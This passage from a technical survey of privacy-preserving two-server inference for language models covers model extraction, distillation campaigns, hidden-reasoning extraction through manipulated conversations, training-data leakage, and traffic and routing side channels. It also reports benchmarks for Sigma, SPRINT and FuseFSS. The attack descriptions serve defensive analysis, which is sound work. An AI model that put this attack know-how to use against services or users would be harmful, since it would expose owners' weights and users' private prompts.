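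Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, examined services that accept a bias but withhold all scores. In one experiment, they recovered an equivalent form of a small model's final layer from the chosen tokens alone. They also found that rounding in floating-point addition reveals the absolute level of the scores, which earlier attacks could not determine. This leak comes from the uneven spacing of floating-point numbers, so it should not carry over directly to secret-shared systems that use evenly spaced fixed-point numbers in a ring.

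Ellis and colleagues describe a third method, which needs only text. It estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts the model can recall.

| Work | What the user needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | A bias, and preferably log-probabilities | The final layer of two models, and the width of three more |
| Chen and Gong | Text and a bias | The final layer of a small model |
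| Ellis and colleagues | One log-probability per token, and response times | Rough width, depth and size |
| Tests of obscure facts | Text | Rough size |

### Copying a model from its text

A competitor may not need a model's weights, because it can train a new model on the original's answers. This is called distillation, and it gives the new model similar abilities with different weights. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that distillation through a commercial interface works from the outputs alone, without access to scores.

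Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this copying, in more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on such copying (2026). They described billions of tokens extracted since late 2024 and said that the copying significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

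Providers usually withhold the reasoning a model writes before answering, and some campaigns try to obtain it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who obtained such reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Secret sharing would not have stopped them, because it protects data on the servers, which they never attacked.

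Providers have had some success in limiting this. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), links the drop to tighter restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). These figures concern hidden reasoning, and a customer can still train a model on the answers the service is meant to provide.

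Withholding the reasoning would be harder in a two-server system. The servers cannot see where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, so they would have to find the boundary by computing on shares. Opening one bit per token to mark the boundary would show them how long the model had reasoned.

### When the user is one of the computing parties

The attacks above treat the model as a black box. In the client-server arrangement, the user's machine is one of the two computing parties, which makes a stronger attack possible. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest user in this position could learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack. The attack worked against many of the leading protocols of the time, all of which assumed a semi-honest user.

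Slides for *MUSE*, by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, explain how the attack works. Non-linear functions make it difficult to extract a model's weights because they erase information about the layer before them, as ReLU does when it replaces negative numbers with zero. In a client-server protocol, the user's machine holds a share of the result after each layer. It can tamper with its shares to prevent this erasure, which makes the network behave like a set of linear equations. The attack recovered weights exactly, on networks 100 times deeper than those in the best earlier attack.

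Withholding scores does not solve this problem. *SEEK* (2022) attacked protocols of the same kind that return only a class label, such as "cat". For ResNet-18, an image classifier, the attack needed fewer than 50 queries on average to recover each weight. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so recovering all of them could still take more than 500 million queries.

The repair in *Muse* attaches authentication tags to the user's shares so that the server can detect tampering. After the input arrives, the repaired protocol takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a similar semi-honest one. Most of the overhead is in preprocessing, where Srinivasan and colleagues report about 20 times as much communication. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later designed a more efficient protocol against the same kind of user in *SIMC*, which *SIMC 2.0* (2022) aimed to improve on.

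The attack should not work in the outsourced arrangement if the user acts alone, because the user only sends shares of the prompt and receives shares of the answer, and so has no intermediate shares to tamper with. This is inferred from how the attack works, since the *Muse* experiments covered only client-server protocols for image classifiers. It also assumes that both servers follow the protocol. A cheating server working with a user would hold a share after every layer, as the user does in *Muse*, and the semi-honest proof does not cover that case.

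Sigma is a client-server system with a semi-honest proof, so that proof offers the model owner no protection against this kind of cheating.

### Training data in the answers

Answers can also expose the owner's training data. Language models memorise some of their training text and may repeat it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors queried GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. The risk is more serious for a company that trains a model on medical records or customer messages and then opens it to outside users.

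*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines extraction as the model producing protected text in response to some input. In the targeted form, the attacker supplies the beginning of a training passage and the model completes it with the original ending. The definition covers services that return only text and services that also return some or all of the scores. Withholding scores cannot rule out this leak, because the returned text may itself be the protected text.

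Differential privacy addresses the problem during training. It requires that adding or removing any one training record makes little difference to the resulting model. Formally, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a small chance that the protection fails. In practice, the owner limits how much each record can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

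### SPRINT

SPRINT, the system by Capano and colleagues that splits only a small set of added weights, combines differential privacy with two-server inference. The noise added for differential privacy protects the training data from users, and secret sharing protects the added weights, the prompt and the answer from the servers.

The two methods fit together because both work better when few weights are private. The noise does more damage as the number of trained weights grows, and every secret weight adds traffic between the servers. SPRINT therefore leaves each weight matrix W₀ of the public RoBERTa model unchanged and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices A and B. For activations X, the layer computes

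Y = X·W₀ + (X·A)·B.

The formula omits a constant scaling factor. The owner fills A with values that do not depend on the private data and never changes them, so A can be public. The owner trains only B and the final classifier on the private data, so the other roughly 99% of the parameters can stay in plaintext.

For a 768 × 768 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. The servers can multiply X by W₀ and by A locally. They need triples only to multiply X·A, which has 2,048 entries for a 128-token input, by B, which has 12,288. They open 14,336 numbers in all, 48 times fewer than the 688,128 they would open if the whole matrix were secret. Across all such layers, Capano and colleagues measured a drop from 1.43 to 0.02 gigabytes and from 10.4 to 2.3 seconds.

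SPRINT also simplifies softmax. It limits every attention score to between −50 and 50, so the servers can subtract 50 from each score instead of searching for the largest. Applying the limit requires an extra function, but the two changes together still roughly halve the total time and traffic. The owner trains the adapter with the same approximate functions the servers will use. When the researchers used the standard GELU formula instead, the underlying framework, CrypTen, overflowed and the answers were no better than guesses.

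On a fast local network, SPRINT takes 32.6 seconds per text, while SHAFT, an earlier system also built on CrypTen, takes 51.2 seconds. This makes SPRINT 1.6 times faster locally, compared with 1.2 times faster over slower networks. Public weights account for less than half of the local gain. Judging by the layer timings, keeping all the weights secret would add about 8 seconds and still leave SPRINT faster than SHAFT. Hiding the weights from the servers is therefore not the main source of running time for a model of this size on a fast network.

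The accuracy figures below come from four tests of language understanding, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

| Test | Standard private adapter, unprotected inference | SPRINT, unprotected inference | SPRINT on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 83.5% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| QNLI | 87.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| QQP | 85.7% | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Running the model on shares lowers SPRINT's accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with its own unprotected version. But SPRINT is up to about 5 points less accurate than an earlier method that also used differential privacy. Capano and colleagues suggest that training for only ten passes over the data may explain the difference.

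The privacy guarantee is weaker than the term may suggest. All four models use ε = 8, a common choice in this research. Ignoring δ, this allows evidence that multiplies the odds that a certain record was in the training data by up to e⁸, or about 2,981. An attacker who starts with an even chance of being right could therefore become 99.97% sure. With ε = 1, the limit would be 73%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. The guarantee also applies to single records, so it weakens for a secret that appears in many of them, and it doesn't account for the many trial runs used to choose the training settings.

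SPRINT does not hide the base model, the A matrices or the architecture from the servers. The noise protects only the fine-tuning data, not the text used to train the public base model. A user can still learn about the adapter through repeated queries, because the answers depend on its weights. The published tests cover only classification, so they do not show how well the method would limit memorised passages in generated text.

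The security proof also relies on CrypTen's truncation method, and so inherits the gap described earlier.

### Defences when the servers cannot read the prompts

The operators of a secret-shared service can still control access by requiring identification and payment and by closing accounts. They can also count requests and tokens, because the protocol leaves both visible. In the outsourced arrangement, the model owner would have to rely on the operators to enforce these controls.

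Such limits slow an attacker down but are easy to get around by spreading requests across many accounts, such as the 24,000 in Anthropic's report. The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI also describes attackers routing requests through cloud providers, proxy services, and resellers that obscure who the customer is.

Limits that depend on the prompt are harder to enforce. Carlini and colleagues consider capping the number of biased queries for any one prompt, which requires the service to recognise a repeated prompt. Two servers cannot recognise one from their shares, because the same prompt is split into unrelated shares each time. They would need another secure computation to compare the new prompt with stored ones.

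A service can still refuse to accept a bias, and it can withhold scores if the servers choose each token on shares. *DistillGuard* also lists watermarks as a defence, which are statistical patterns in the text that can later expose a model trained on it. But if the user's device receives the scores and chooses the tokens, the user can leave the pattern out. Safeguards trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, remain because they are part of the weights.

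Detecting abuse from prompts and answers takes much more time and network traffic under secret sharing, because the scanner itself has to run as a private inference. Ordinary providers can scan the text directly for attempts at copying and for other misuse, such as requests for help with weapons. SPRINT's timings give a rough idea of the overhead, since a scanner is also a classifier. A scanner the size of RoBERTa would add about 33 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes of traffic for each 128-token text on a local network. With graphics processors and batches of 32 texts, the time falls to about 12 seconds per text.

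A single scan may also miss copying. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query can look plausible, and the suspicious signal may build up only over many requests. A two-server version would have to keep shares of past prompts, or of scores derived from them, and combine them securely. Storing shares for longer gives an intruder more time to collect both halves. The servers must also open the verdict to act on it, which reveals something about the user's prompts, so the security proof would have to list the verdict as permitted leakage.

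## What lengths, timing and data-dependent shortcuts reveal

Two servers that follow the protocol and never collude still learn when each request arrives, which network address it comes from and, if the user pays, which account to charge. They also learn how many tokens the prompt and the answer have, which the security proofs treat as permitted leakage. Das and colleagues add batch size and traffic volume to the list, and find that some papers include such leakage in the formal security model, some declare it out of scope, and others do not mention it.

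*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that the number of tokens in an answer can alone expose the target language of a translation or the category a model assigned to a text. An outside observer has to estimate that number from the total response time, but the two inference servers know it exactly.

### Padding prompts and answers

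The user can hide a prompt's length by adding dummy tokens up to a standard length. The servers process the dummies like real tokens. The user sends them shares of a list that marks which tokens are real, so that attention ignores the dummies.

Ma and colleagues' system ran BERT-base on 32 tokens in 0.55 seconds with 0.18 gigabytes of traffic, and on 512 tokens in 5.3 seconds with 6.3 gigabytes, not counting preprocessing. Padding every 32-token prompt to 512 tokens to hide its length would therefore take about 10 times as long and use about 35 times as much traffic. A compromise that takes less time and traffic is to pad each prompt to the next of a few sizes, such as 64, 128, 256 or 512. The servers would then learn only that a 70-token prompt had between 65 and 128 tokens.

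To hide the length of an answer, the servers must always generate the same number of tokens. If that number is 500, a 50-token answer takes 500 steps instead of 50, so 90% of the steps are wasted. Each extra step also uses up fresh masks, keys and triples. The attention work grows faster than the number of steps, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. With a 128-token prompt and a KV cache, each attention head compares queries with cached keys about 7,700 times over 50 steps and about 189,000 times over 500, which is 25 times as many. At one second per step, the servers would take more than eight minutes instead of 50 seconds.

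The user doesn't have to wait that long. If the servers send shares of each token as they produce it, the user's device can recognise the end marker after 50 steps and ignore the rest. But if the user then disconnects or immediately sends a follow-up question, the servers can guess when the real answer ended. Rounding the number of steps up to the next hundred would only double it in this example, but would reveal the answer's length to within a hundred tokens.

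### What eavesdroppers learned from ordinary chat services

Internet encryption hides the content of a message but not its size. Chat services usually send an answer token by token, so the size of each encrypted message depends on the length of the token inside. In 2024 Roy Weiss and co-authors used these sizes to work out the sequence of token lengths, and trained a language model to turn such sequences into plausible sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

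McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to infer a conversation's topic rather than its words. They asked 28 commercially hosted models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, up to 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to spot the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages.

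The classifiers' scores reflect both precision (the proportion of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the proportion of conversations about the topic that are flagged). A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and 71% on the most resistant one. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations, scores kept rising as the classifiers got more training data.

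McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could catch a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm. This estimate is shaky because the test used only about 2,340 unrelated questions, too few to measure a very low false-alarm rate. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% if the attacker tries to catch half of the money-laundering conversations, a drop that a single false alarm in the test would cause. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively.

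They tested three defences, all on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that stayed vulnerable under each of them.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, reports that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft have deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service add random text to each message, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. That view is plausible despite a score of 92.9%, because other services with scores around 90% had a projected precision below 3% when the attacker tried to catch a tenth of the conversations. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted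 chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice.

Another study, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a fast method guess several tokens that the main model then checks together. The number of correct guesses depends on the text and affects the traffic. From this pattern, an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was 78% to 100% across four versions of the technique when the models' answers varied little, and 24% to nearly 100% when they varied more. Picking a prompt at random would be right 2% of the time. The suggested defences again include padding the messages and grouping tokens.

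### Which signals remain with two servers

No published study has tested this kind of traffic analysis on a secret-shared language model, but the protocols give some indication of which signals would remain.

| Signal | In a two-server system |
|---|---|
| Length of each word | Hidden, if every token travels as a share of fixed size |
| Number of tokens | Visible to both servers, and to anyone watching the network, unless padded |
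| Time taken by each token | Should not depend on the text, if every step does the same work |
| Time of the request and identity of the user | Visible |

A share of a token ID takes 8 bytes in a 64-bit ring, whether the token is "a" or "constitutional". Message sizes would therefore not reveal the token lengths that the 2024 attack relies on, and other attacks based on message size would lose most of their information. Sending the whole answer at once would also hide the timing of each token from a network observer who sees only the user's connections. The servers, and anyone who can watch the traffic between them, could still count the tokens.

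The classifiers that McDonald and Bar Or trained on timing alone are the closest published guide to what would still leak, since they could also use the number of messages. None scored above 85.4%. But they were trained on traffic from ordinary services, where the time between messages can depend on the text, so this figure does not apply directly to a protocol that does the same work for every token.

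### Why the servers do not branch

Ordinary software saves time by skipping work that an input does not need. Two servers cannot do this safely with secret inputs, because they would have to open the bit that determines whether to skip a step. Even if they could keep the bit hidden, the shorter running time would reveal it.

The servers therefore compute both alternatives and use a shared bit to select one. If the alternatives give u and v, and the secret bit b is 1 when u is the right one, the result is

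v + b·(u − v).

With u = 75, v = 30 and b = 1, this gives 30 + 45 = 75. The servers carry out the same operations when b is 0. Loops must also run a fixed number of times, even if some inputs would finish early. Ma and colleagues build their compiled functions this way, so the choice of steps does not depend on secret data.

In a large model, this means the servers do a lot of work whose results they then discard. Several recent systems try to skip some of that work, but the amount they skip can reveal something about the prompt.

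### Dropping unimportant tokens

Many tokens contribute little to the result, so a model can drop some of them partway through so that later layers process fewer. The CipherPrune system drops every token whose importance score is below a fixed threshold. It hides the tokens and their scores, but both computing parties can see how many tokens remain after each layer, and those numbers depend on the prompt. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a fingerprint because the same prompt always produces the same numbers, but does not report recovering any prompt from it.

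SecDTD always drops half of the remaining tokens at layers chosen in advance. In one set-up for BERT-base, 128 tokens become 64 after the first layer, 32 after the fifth and 16 after the eighth, whatever the prompt. To choose which half to drop, the parties must find the median importance score without revealing how the tokens rank. Sorting 256 scores would take 4,608 secure comparisons. SecDTD instead repeatedly compares all the scores with a hidden pivot and marks the eliminated ones with secret-shared bits, leaving them in place so that neither party knows which they are.

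On a fast local network, SecDTD processed a text in 894 seconds with two processor threads. CipherPrune took 1,547 seconds, and the underlying system took 3,226 seconds without dropping any tokens. Much of SecDTD's advantage comes from dropping tokens before the softmax step, but the result still shows that a system can fix the number of tokens and remain fast.

The search for the median may leak a little, however, because it runs until it converges and its number of steps varies. For 128-token inputs, the average number of comparisons ranged from 176 on one task to 404 on another. Cai and colleagues choose the first pivot at random so that the same input does not always produce the same pattern, but the number of steps may still depend on the prompt.

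### Sending tokens to selected experts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward step with a large set of smaller networks, called experts. A routing step sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more weights without a matching increase in computation.

The choice of experts depends heavily on the input. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the tenth layer of a DeepSeek model and found that mathematical questions frequently activated experts 3 and 60, while text-reasoning tasks used the experts evenly. Even the number of tokens sent to each expert can therefore indicate what kind of question a user asked.

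In client-server systems, the server holds the weights in plaintext. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a server would see which expert's weights it used for each token. In the outsourced arrangement, both operators would learn the same thing if they fetched shares of only the selected weights. The servers could hide the selection by running every expert on every token and discarding most of the results, but for a model that uses 4 of its 60 experts, this takes 15 times as much expert computation.

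SecMoE hides the choice by combining the experts' weights before using them. If t is an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others, the server computes

W = t₁·W₁ + t₂·W₂ + … + tₙ·Wₙ.

The server uses every expert's weights in the same way to produce an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights. It then runs only that expert, although multiplying encrypted weights by encrypted activations takes more work than using plaintext weights. In tests, SecMoE was 1.3 to 3.8 times faster than the best earlier protocols, and it took 15.2 times as long when the model was made 63 times larger. If the weights were also split between two servers, the servers would need a secret multiplication for every weight of every expert, which would make this method much less attractive.

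CryptoMoE gives every expert the same number of tokens, so the parties see only that fixed limit. For example, if 128 tokens each go to 4 of 60 experts, an expert receives about 8.5 on average, so the system might set the limit at 9. It fills empty places with dummy tokens and discards the excess at popular experts, which means a prompt that relies heavily on one expert loses some of that expert's processing. Discarding tokens at random lowered accuracy by up to 7%, but keeping the tokens for which the router was most confident preserved 99.2% of the original accuracy on average. The system ran 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than one that used every expert.

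Two other studies support the concern about routing. *MoEcho* (2025) describes four side channels in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, where uneven loads change computing time on CPUs and resource use on GPUs. *CipherGenome* (2026) runs the experts of a 15-billion-parameter genome model under homomorphic encryption. The amount of work for each expert still varied after the tokens were encrypted, so each layer needed padding to reduce routing leakage to near chance.

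### Drafting with a public model

Speculative decoding is especially attractive for private inference because much of the delay comes from waiting for messages, and the parties wait the same number of times however many tokens they process together. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* that processing 8 tokens took 1.2 times as long as processing one, and 16 took 1.5 times as long.

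In a system called Post, the user's device runs a small public model that drafts several tokens. The user and the model owner's server then check all of them in one secure pass through the private model. Suppose the public model gave a token a probability of q and the private model gives it p. Post always accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise rejects it with probability 1 − p/q. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.4, the chance of rejection is 20%. After a rejection, the user draws a replacement from a distribution adjusted so that the final text follows the private model's probabilities exactly. Post generated text 2.1 to 6.0 times faster than a secure system that produced one token at a time.

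The user learns which draft tokens the private model rejected and receives its full list of probabilities for the next token. Li and colleagues argue that standard secure decoding reveals just as much. That is true if the user normally receives the probabilities, but a system in which the servers choose each token by computing on shares would reveal less about the weights. Post also works better if the owner distills the private model into the public one, which gives users a partial copy of the private model.

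The server does not learn which tokens were accepted, because only the user opens the results, and the user fetches the probabilities by oblivious transfer. The server sees how many passes the answer takes, which depends on the text's length and predictability. Any deployment would also have to hide how many tokens each pass accepted when it removes the rejected ones from the KV cache. Otherwise the server would see the kind of pattern that identified prompts in the study of ordinary speculative decoding.

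Post is a client-server system, so the user's device already takes part in every step. In the outsourced arrangement, drafting on the user's device would require the user to stay online after sending the prompt. The two servers could not draft in plaintext instead, because the public model would need the prompt in plaintext.

### Small leaks from both shares

Besides revealing how much work it does, a server can leak parts of its shares, for example through its power use or memory activity. The security proofs allow one server to reveal everything it holds but assume that the other reveals nothing, so they do not cover a small leak from each.

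Such leaks can combine easily in a ring of size 2ⁿ. The lowest bit of a number shows whether it is odd or even, and because 2ⁿ is even, wrapping around doesn't change whether a sum is odd or even. In the earlier example, the shares of 25 were 200 and 81. One is even and the other odd, so the secret must be odd. The lowest three bits of both shares give the secret's remainder after division by 8, which narrows 256 possibilities to 32. The highest four bits show that the shares lie between 192 and 207 and between 80 and 95, so the secret must be between 16 and 46.

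To exploit this, an operator would need a leak from only one other machine. The first server's operator already knows its own share, 200, so every bit learned about the other share, 81, narrows down the secret. A leak from the dealer is even more damaging because both servers see the masked values. If the lowest bit of a mask leaks, either server can work out the lowest bit of the secret.

In 2018 Fabrice Benhamouda and co-authors studied this problem under the name "local leakage". In their model, an attacker learns a limited number of bits about each share, computed in any way from that share alone. They proved that additive sharing withstands such leakage if the arithmetic is modulo a large prime and there are enough parties. Two-server inference systems usually meet neither condition.

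Switching to a prime modulus would not help much with only two shares. With the prime 251 and a secret of 25, the two shares add up to 276 in 225 of the 251 possible draws, and to 25 in the other 26. The total is therefore usually even, whereas for a secret of 24 it is usually odd. Someone who knows only whether each share is odd or even can tell 24 from 25 about 90% of the time. Later work by Hemanta Maji and co-authors studied this kind of leak and found that it weakens as the number of shares grows.

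Noise makes combining leaks harder. If an attacker reads the lowest bit of each share correctly 60% of the time, the combined result is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). For this reason, smart card designers split secrets into shares to make power measurements less useful. In 2000, Thomas Messerges showed that power measurements could still defeat a two-share design on a single chip. Attacking two inference servers would be harder, because the attacker would need to take measurements in two buildings and match them to the same secret value. Nobody has published an attack that recovers a prompt or a model's weights this way.

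The harm would also depend on which values leaked. The lowest bit of an activation is nearly useless on its own because it is only the smallest rounding step, but the shared result of a comparison is either 0 or 1, so its lowest bit is the entire secret. Regularly refreshing the weight shares would stop an attacker from combining readings taken at different times, but the attacker could still combine readings taken from both servers between two refreshes. Akshayaram Srinivasan and Prashant Vasudevan showed in 2019 how to convert ordinary secret sharing into a form that resists local leakage. However, servers can't add two secrets in that form by adding their shares, so the conversion removes the property that makes additive sharing practical for running a language model.

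## Benchmarks of speed, traffic and accuracy

Sigma has run the largest model of any system that keeps the whole computation under conventional cryptography. Gupta and colleagues used it to run the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a 128-token input. A single pass through the model took about 38 seconds, excluding preprocessing. They used two machines, each with 1 terabyte of main memory and one A6000 graphics processor with 46 gigabytes of memory. The local link between the machines carried 9.4 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds.

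The two machines represented the user and the model owner. Sigma masks both the prompt and the weights, so two outside servers running the same steps should take about the same time.

| Model | Sigma, time | Sigma, traffic | CrypTen, time | CrypTen, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 1.51 s | 0.82 GB | 20.45 s | 8.34 GB |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 7.19 s | 4.03 GB | 108.30 s | 46.89 GB |
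| Llama2-7B | 23.09 s | 12.07 GB | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Llama2-13B | 37.59 s | 18.90 GB | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Sigma was 12 to 19 times faster than CrypTen and sent 8 to 12 times less data on the models that both could run, even though Sigma, unlike CrypTen, truncates exactly. Most of the advantage comes from the non-linear functions. In GPT-Neo, GELU took 1.3 seconds with Sigma and 20.4 with CrypTen, and softmax took 0.6 seconds with Sigma and 16.3 with CrypTen.

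PyTorch without protection ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 0.37 seconds. Gupta and colleagues report that Sigma took 27 seconds, or 73 times as long. In their main results, Sigma took 23.09 seconds, which would be 62 times as long.

### The keys take longer than the answer

Before each pass, the dealer must generate fresh keys and send them to the servers.

| Model | Keys per server | Generating them | Delivering them | Running the model |
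|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.29 GB | 1.25 s | 12.16 s | 1.51 s |
| GPT-Neo | 76.19 GB | 6.20 s | 64.84 s | 7.19 s |
| Llama2-7B | 255.41 GB | 20.13 s | 217.37 s | 23.09 s |
| Llama2-13B | 419.01 GB | 40.57 s | 356.61 s | 37.59 s |

Including preprocessing, Sigma takes 435 seconds for Llama2-13B and 261 seconds for Llama2-7B, which is about 700 times the PyTorch time for the 7B model. Sigma's total is still lower than CrypTen's time without preprocessing on every model that both could run.

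The keys also slow the servers down after the prompt arrives. They are too large for the graphics processor's memory, so each server has to copy them from main memory during the computation. With BERT-large, a 330-million-weight model, this copying took half the running time and communication took 28%. A machine with 1 terabyte of main memory can hold the keys for only two passes through Llama2-13B.

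### Later two-server systems

SHAFT, which Andes Kei and Sherman Chow presented in 2025, computes softmax in a fixed number of rounds, regardless of how many scores there are. No published head-to-head timing shows whether it is faster than Sigma. Ma and colleagues tried to run SHAFT on GPT-2, but SHAFT's software was incompatible with their graphics processor. Capano and colleagues' figure of 51.2 seconds per text came from a different model on different hardware.

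*FuseFSS* reports a direct comparison with Sigma. Ma and colleagues replaced Sigma's hand-written non-linear functions with compiled ones, left the rest unchanged, and ran both versions on the same two RTX PRO 6000 graphics processors, one for each party.

| Model, 128 tokens | Sigma | FuseFSS | Speedup | Keys, Sigma | Keys, FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 1.40× | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
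| BERT-large | 4.03 s | 3.00 s | 1.35× | 48.8 GB | 37.1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 1.33× | 15.3 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 6.33 s | 5.12 s | 1.24× | 81.8 GB | 65.7 GB |

The largest speedup, 1.50 times, was on BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million weights. The gain shrinks as models grow because FuseFSS speeds up only the non-linear and rescaling steps, and matrix products take up more of the time in larger models. On the 7- and 8-billion-weight LLaMA models, with inputs of 16 to 64 tokens, the speedup was between 1.05 and 1.22 times. In BERT-base, the steps that FuseFSS improves account for 56% of Sigma's time, so speeding them up could make the whole model at most 2.3 times faster.

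A slower network also reduces the speedup. Ma and colleagues estimated this effect with a formula instead of running the systems on a slower network. For BERT-base, they estimated that the speedup falls from 1.40 times to 1.19 times on a link of 1 gigabyte per second with a 0.5-millisecond delay, and to 1.12 times at 400 megabytes per second and 4 milliseconds. The weights are public by default in their system, so these timings are not a reliable guide to how long inference would take if the weights were hidden too.

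Some of the remaining time comes from padding, a security measure. FuseFSS pads every step to a fixed size so that the size reveals nothing about the secret mask. For one GELU step, this raised the time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

Comparing benchmarks from different papers can easily mislead, as the key sizes show. On all four models above, the keys Ma and colleagues report for Sigma are about 7.4% larger than those Gupta and colleagues report. A gigabyte of 2³⁰ bytes is also about 7.4% larger than one of 10⁹ bytes, so the keys are probably the same size and only the units differ.

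For the more recent design by Xue and colleagues, only modelled timings exist.

### A client-server system without a dealer

Counting the keys can change which system performs better. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues) describes a system in which the user and the model owner compute directly with each other, without anyone supplying keys. It uses homomorphic encryption for matrix products and oblivious transfer for most other steps. On ordinary processors and a 1-gigabit-per-second link, it took 7.96 minutes and transferred 6.27 gigabytes to produce one token from an 8-token prompt with LLaMA-7B.

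That time includes all the work, unlike Sigma's much shorter 23 seconds for 128 tokens. For BERT-base on the same 1-gigabit link, Lu and colleagues measured 2.55 minutes for BumbleBee and estimated about 4 minutes for Sigma, including the time the dealer takes to deliver its keys. They assumed that the dealer sends both servers' keys over one link. If it had a separate link to each server, delivery would take about 2.2 minutes, and the two systems would finish at nearly the same time.

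Like other client-server systems, BumbleBee does not hide the weights from a company that hosts the owner's server.

### Accuracy

Sigma's answers are about as accurate as the unprotected model's. Gupta and colleagues tested the GPT and Llama models on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the next word of a passage. Ma and colleagues used the same test.

| Model | PyTorch (Gupta and colleagues) | Sigma | PyTorch (Ma and colleagues) | FuseFSS |
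|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.46% | 33.28% | 60.59% | 60.90% |
| GPT-Neo | 57.46% | 57.81% | 75.46% | 75.57% |
| Llama2-7B | 70.17% | 69.92% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama2-13B | 73.14% | 72.99% | Not tested | Not tested |

Llama2-13B's drop of 0.15 points corresponds to about 8 of the 5,153 passages. The largest change in either direction was a gain of 2.9 points for BERT-base on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That test has only 408 examples, so the gain amounts to 12 answers. Small gains like this one come from rounding noise rather than real improvement.

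Accuracy figures can be interpreted only against the unprotected baseline from the same paper. The two PyTorch scores for GPT-2 differ by 28 points, presumably because the two groups prepared or scored the test differently. A reader who compared Sigma's 33% with FuseFSS's 61% would wrongly conclude that FuseFSS had improved accuracy.

Each answer in these tests is one word or one label. In a long answer, a rounding difference that changes one token also changes everything the model writes after it. The new text may be just as good, but neither paper measured its quality.

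### Links, storage and long answers

At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an ordinary network connection, the 18.9 gigabytes that Llama2-13B exchanges would take

18.9 × 8 ÷ 1 = 151 seconds.

If the 18.9 gigabytes is the total for both directions and the link can carry 1 gigabit per second each way at once, the time is about half that. Sending each server's keys over the same link would take 56 minutes.

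Storage grows in proportion to the number of weights. At 8 bytes per share, 13 billion weights take up 104 gigabytes on each server, and one trillion take up 8 terabytes. An A6000 holds 46 gigabytes, so each operator would need 174 of them to hold its shares of a trillion-weight model, before counting any keys. The servers could instead keep the shares in main memory or on disk and load them layer by layer, but loading adds time.

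Generating text multiplies all these figures. If Llama2-13B needed a full 128-token pass for each token of a 200-token answer, the totals would be as follows.

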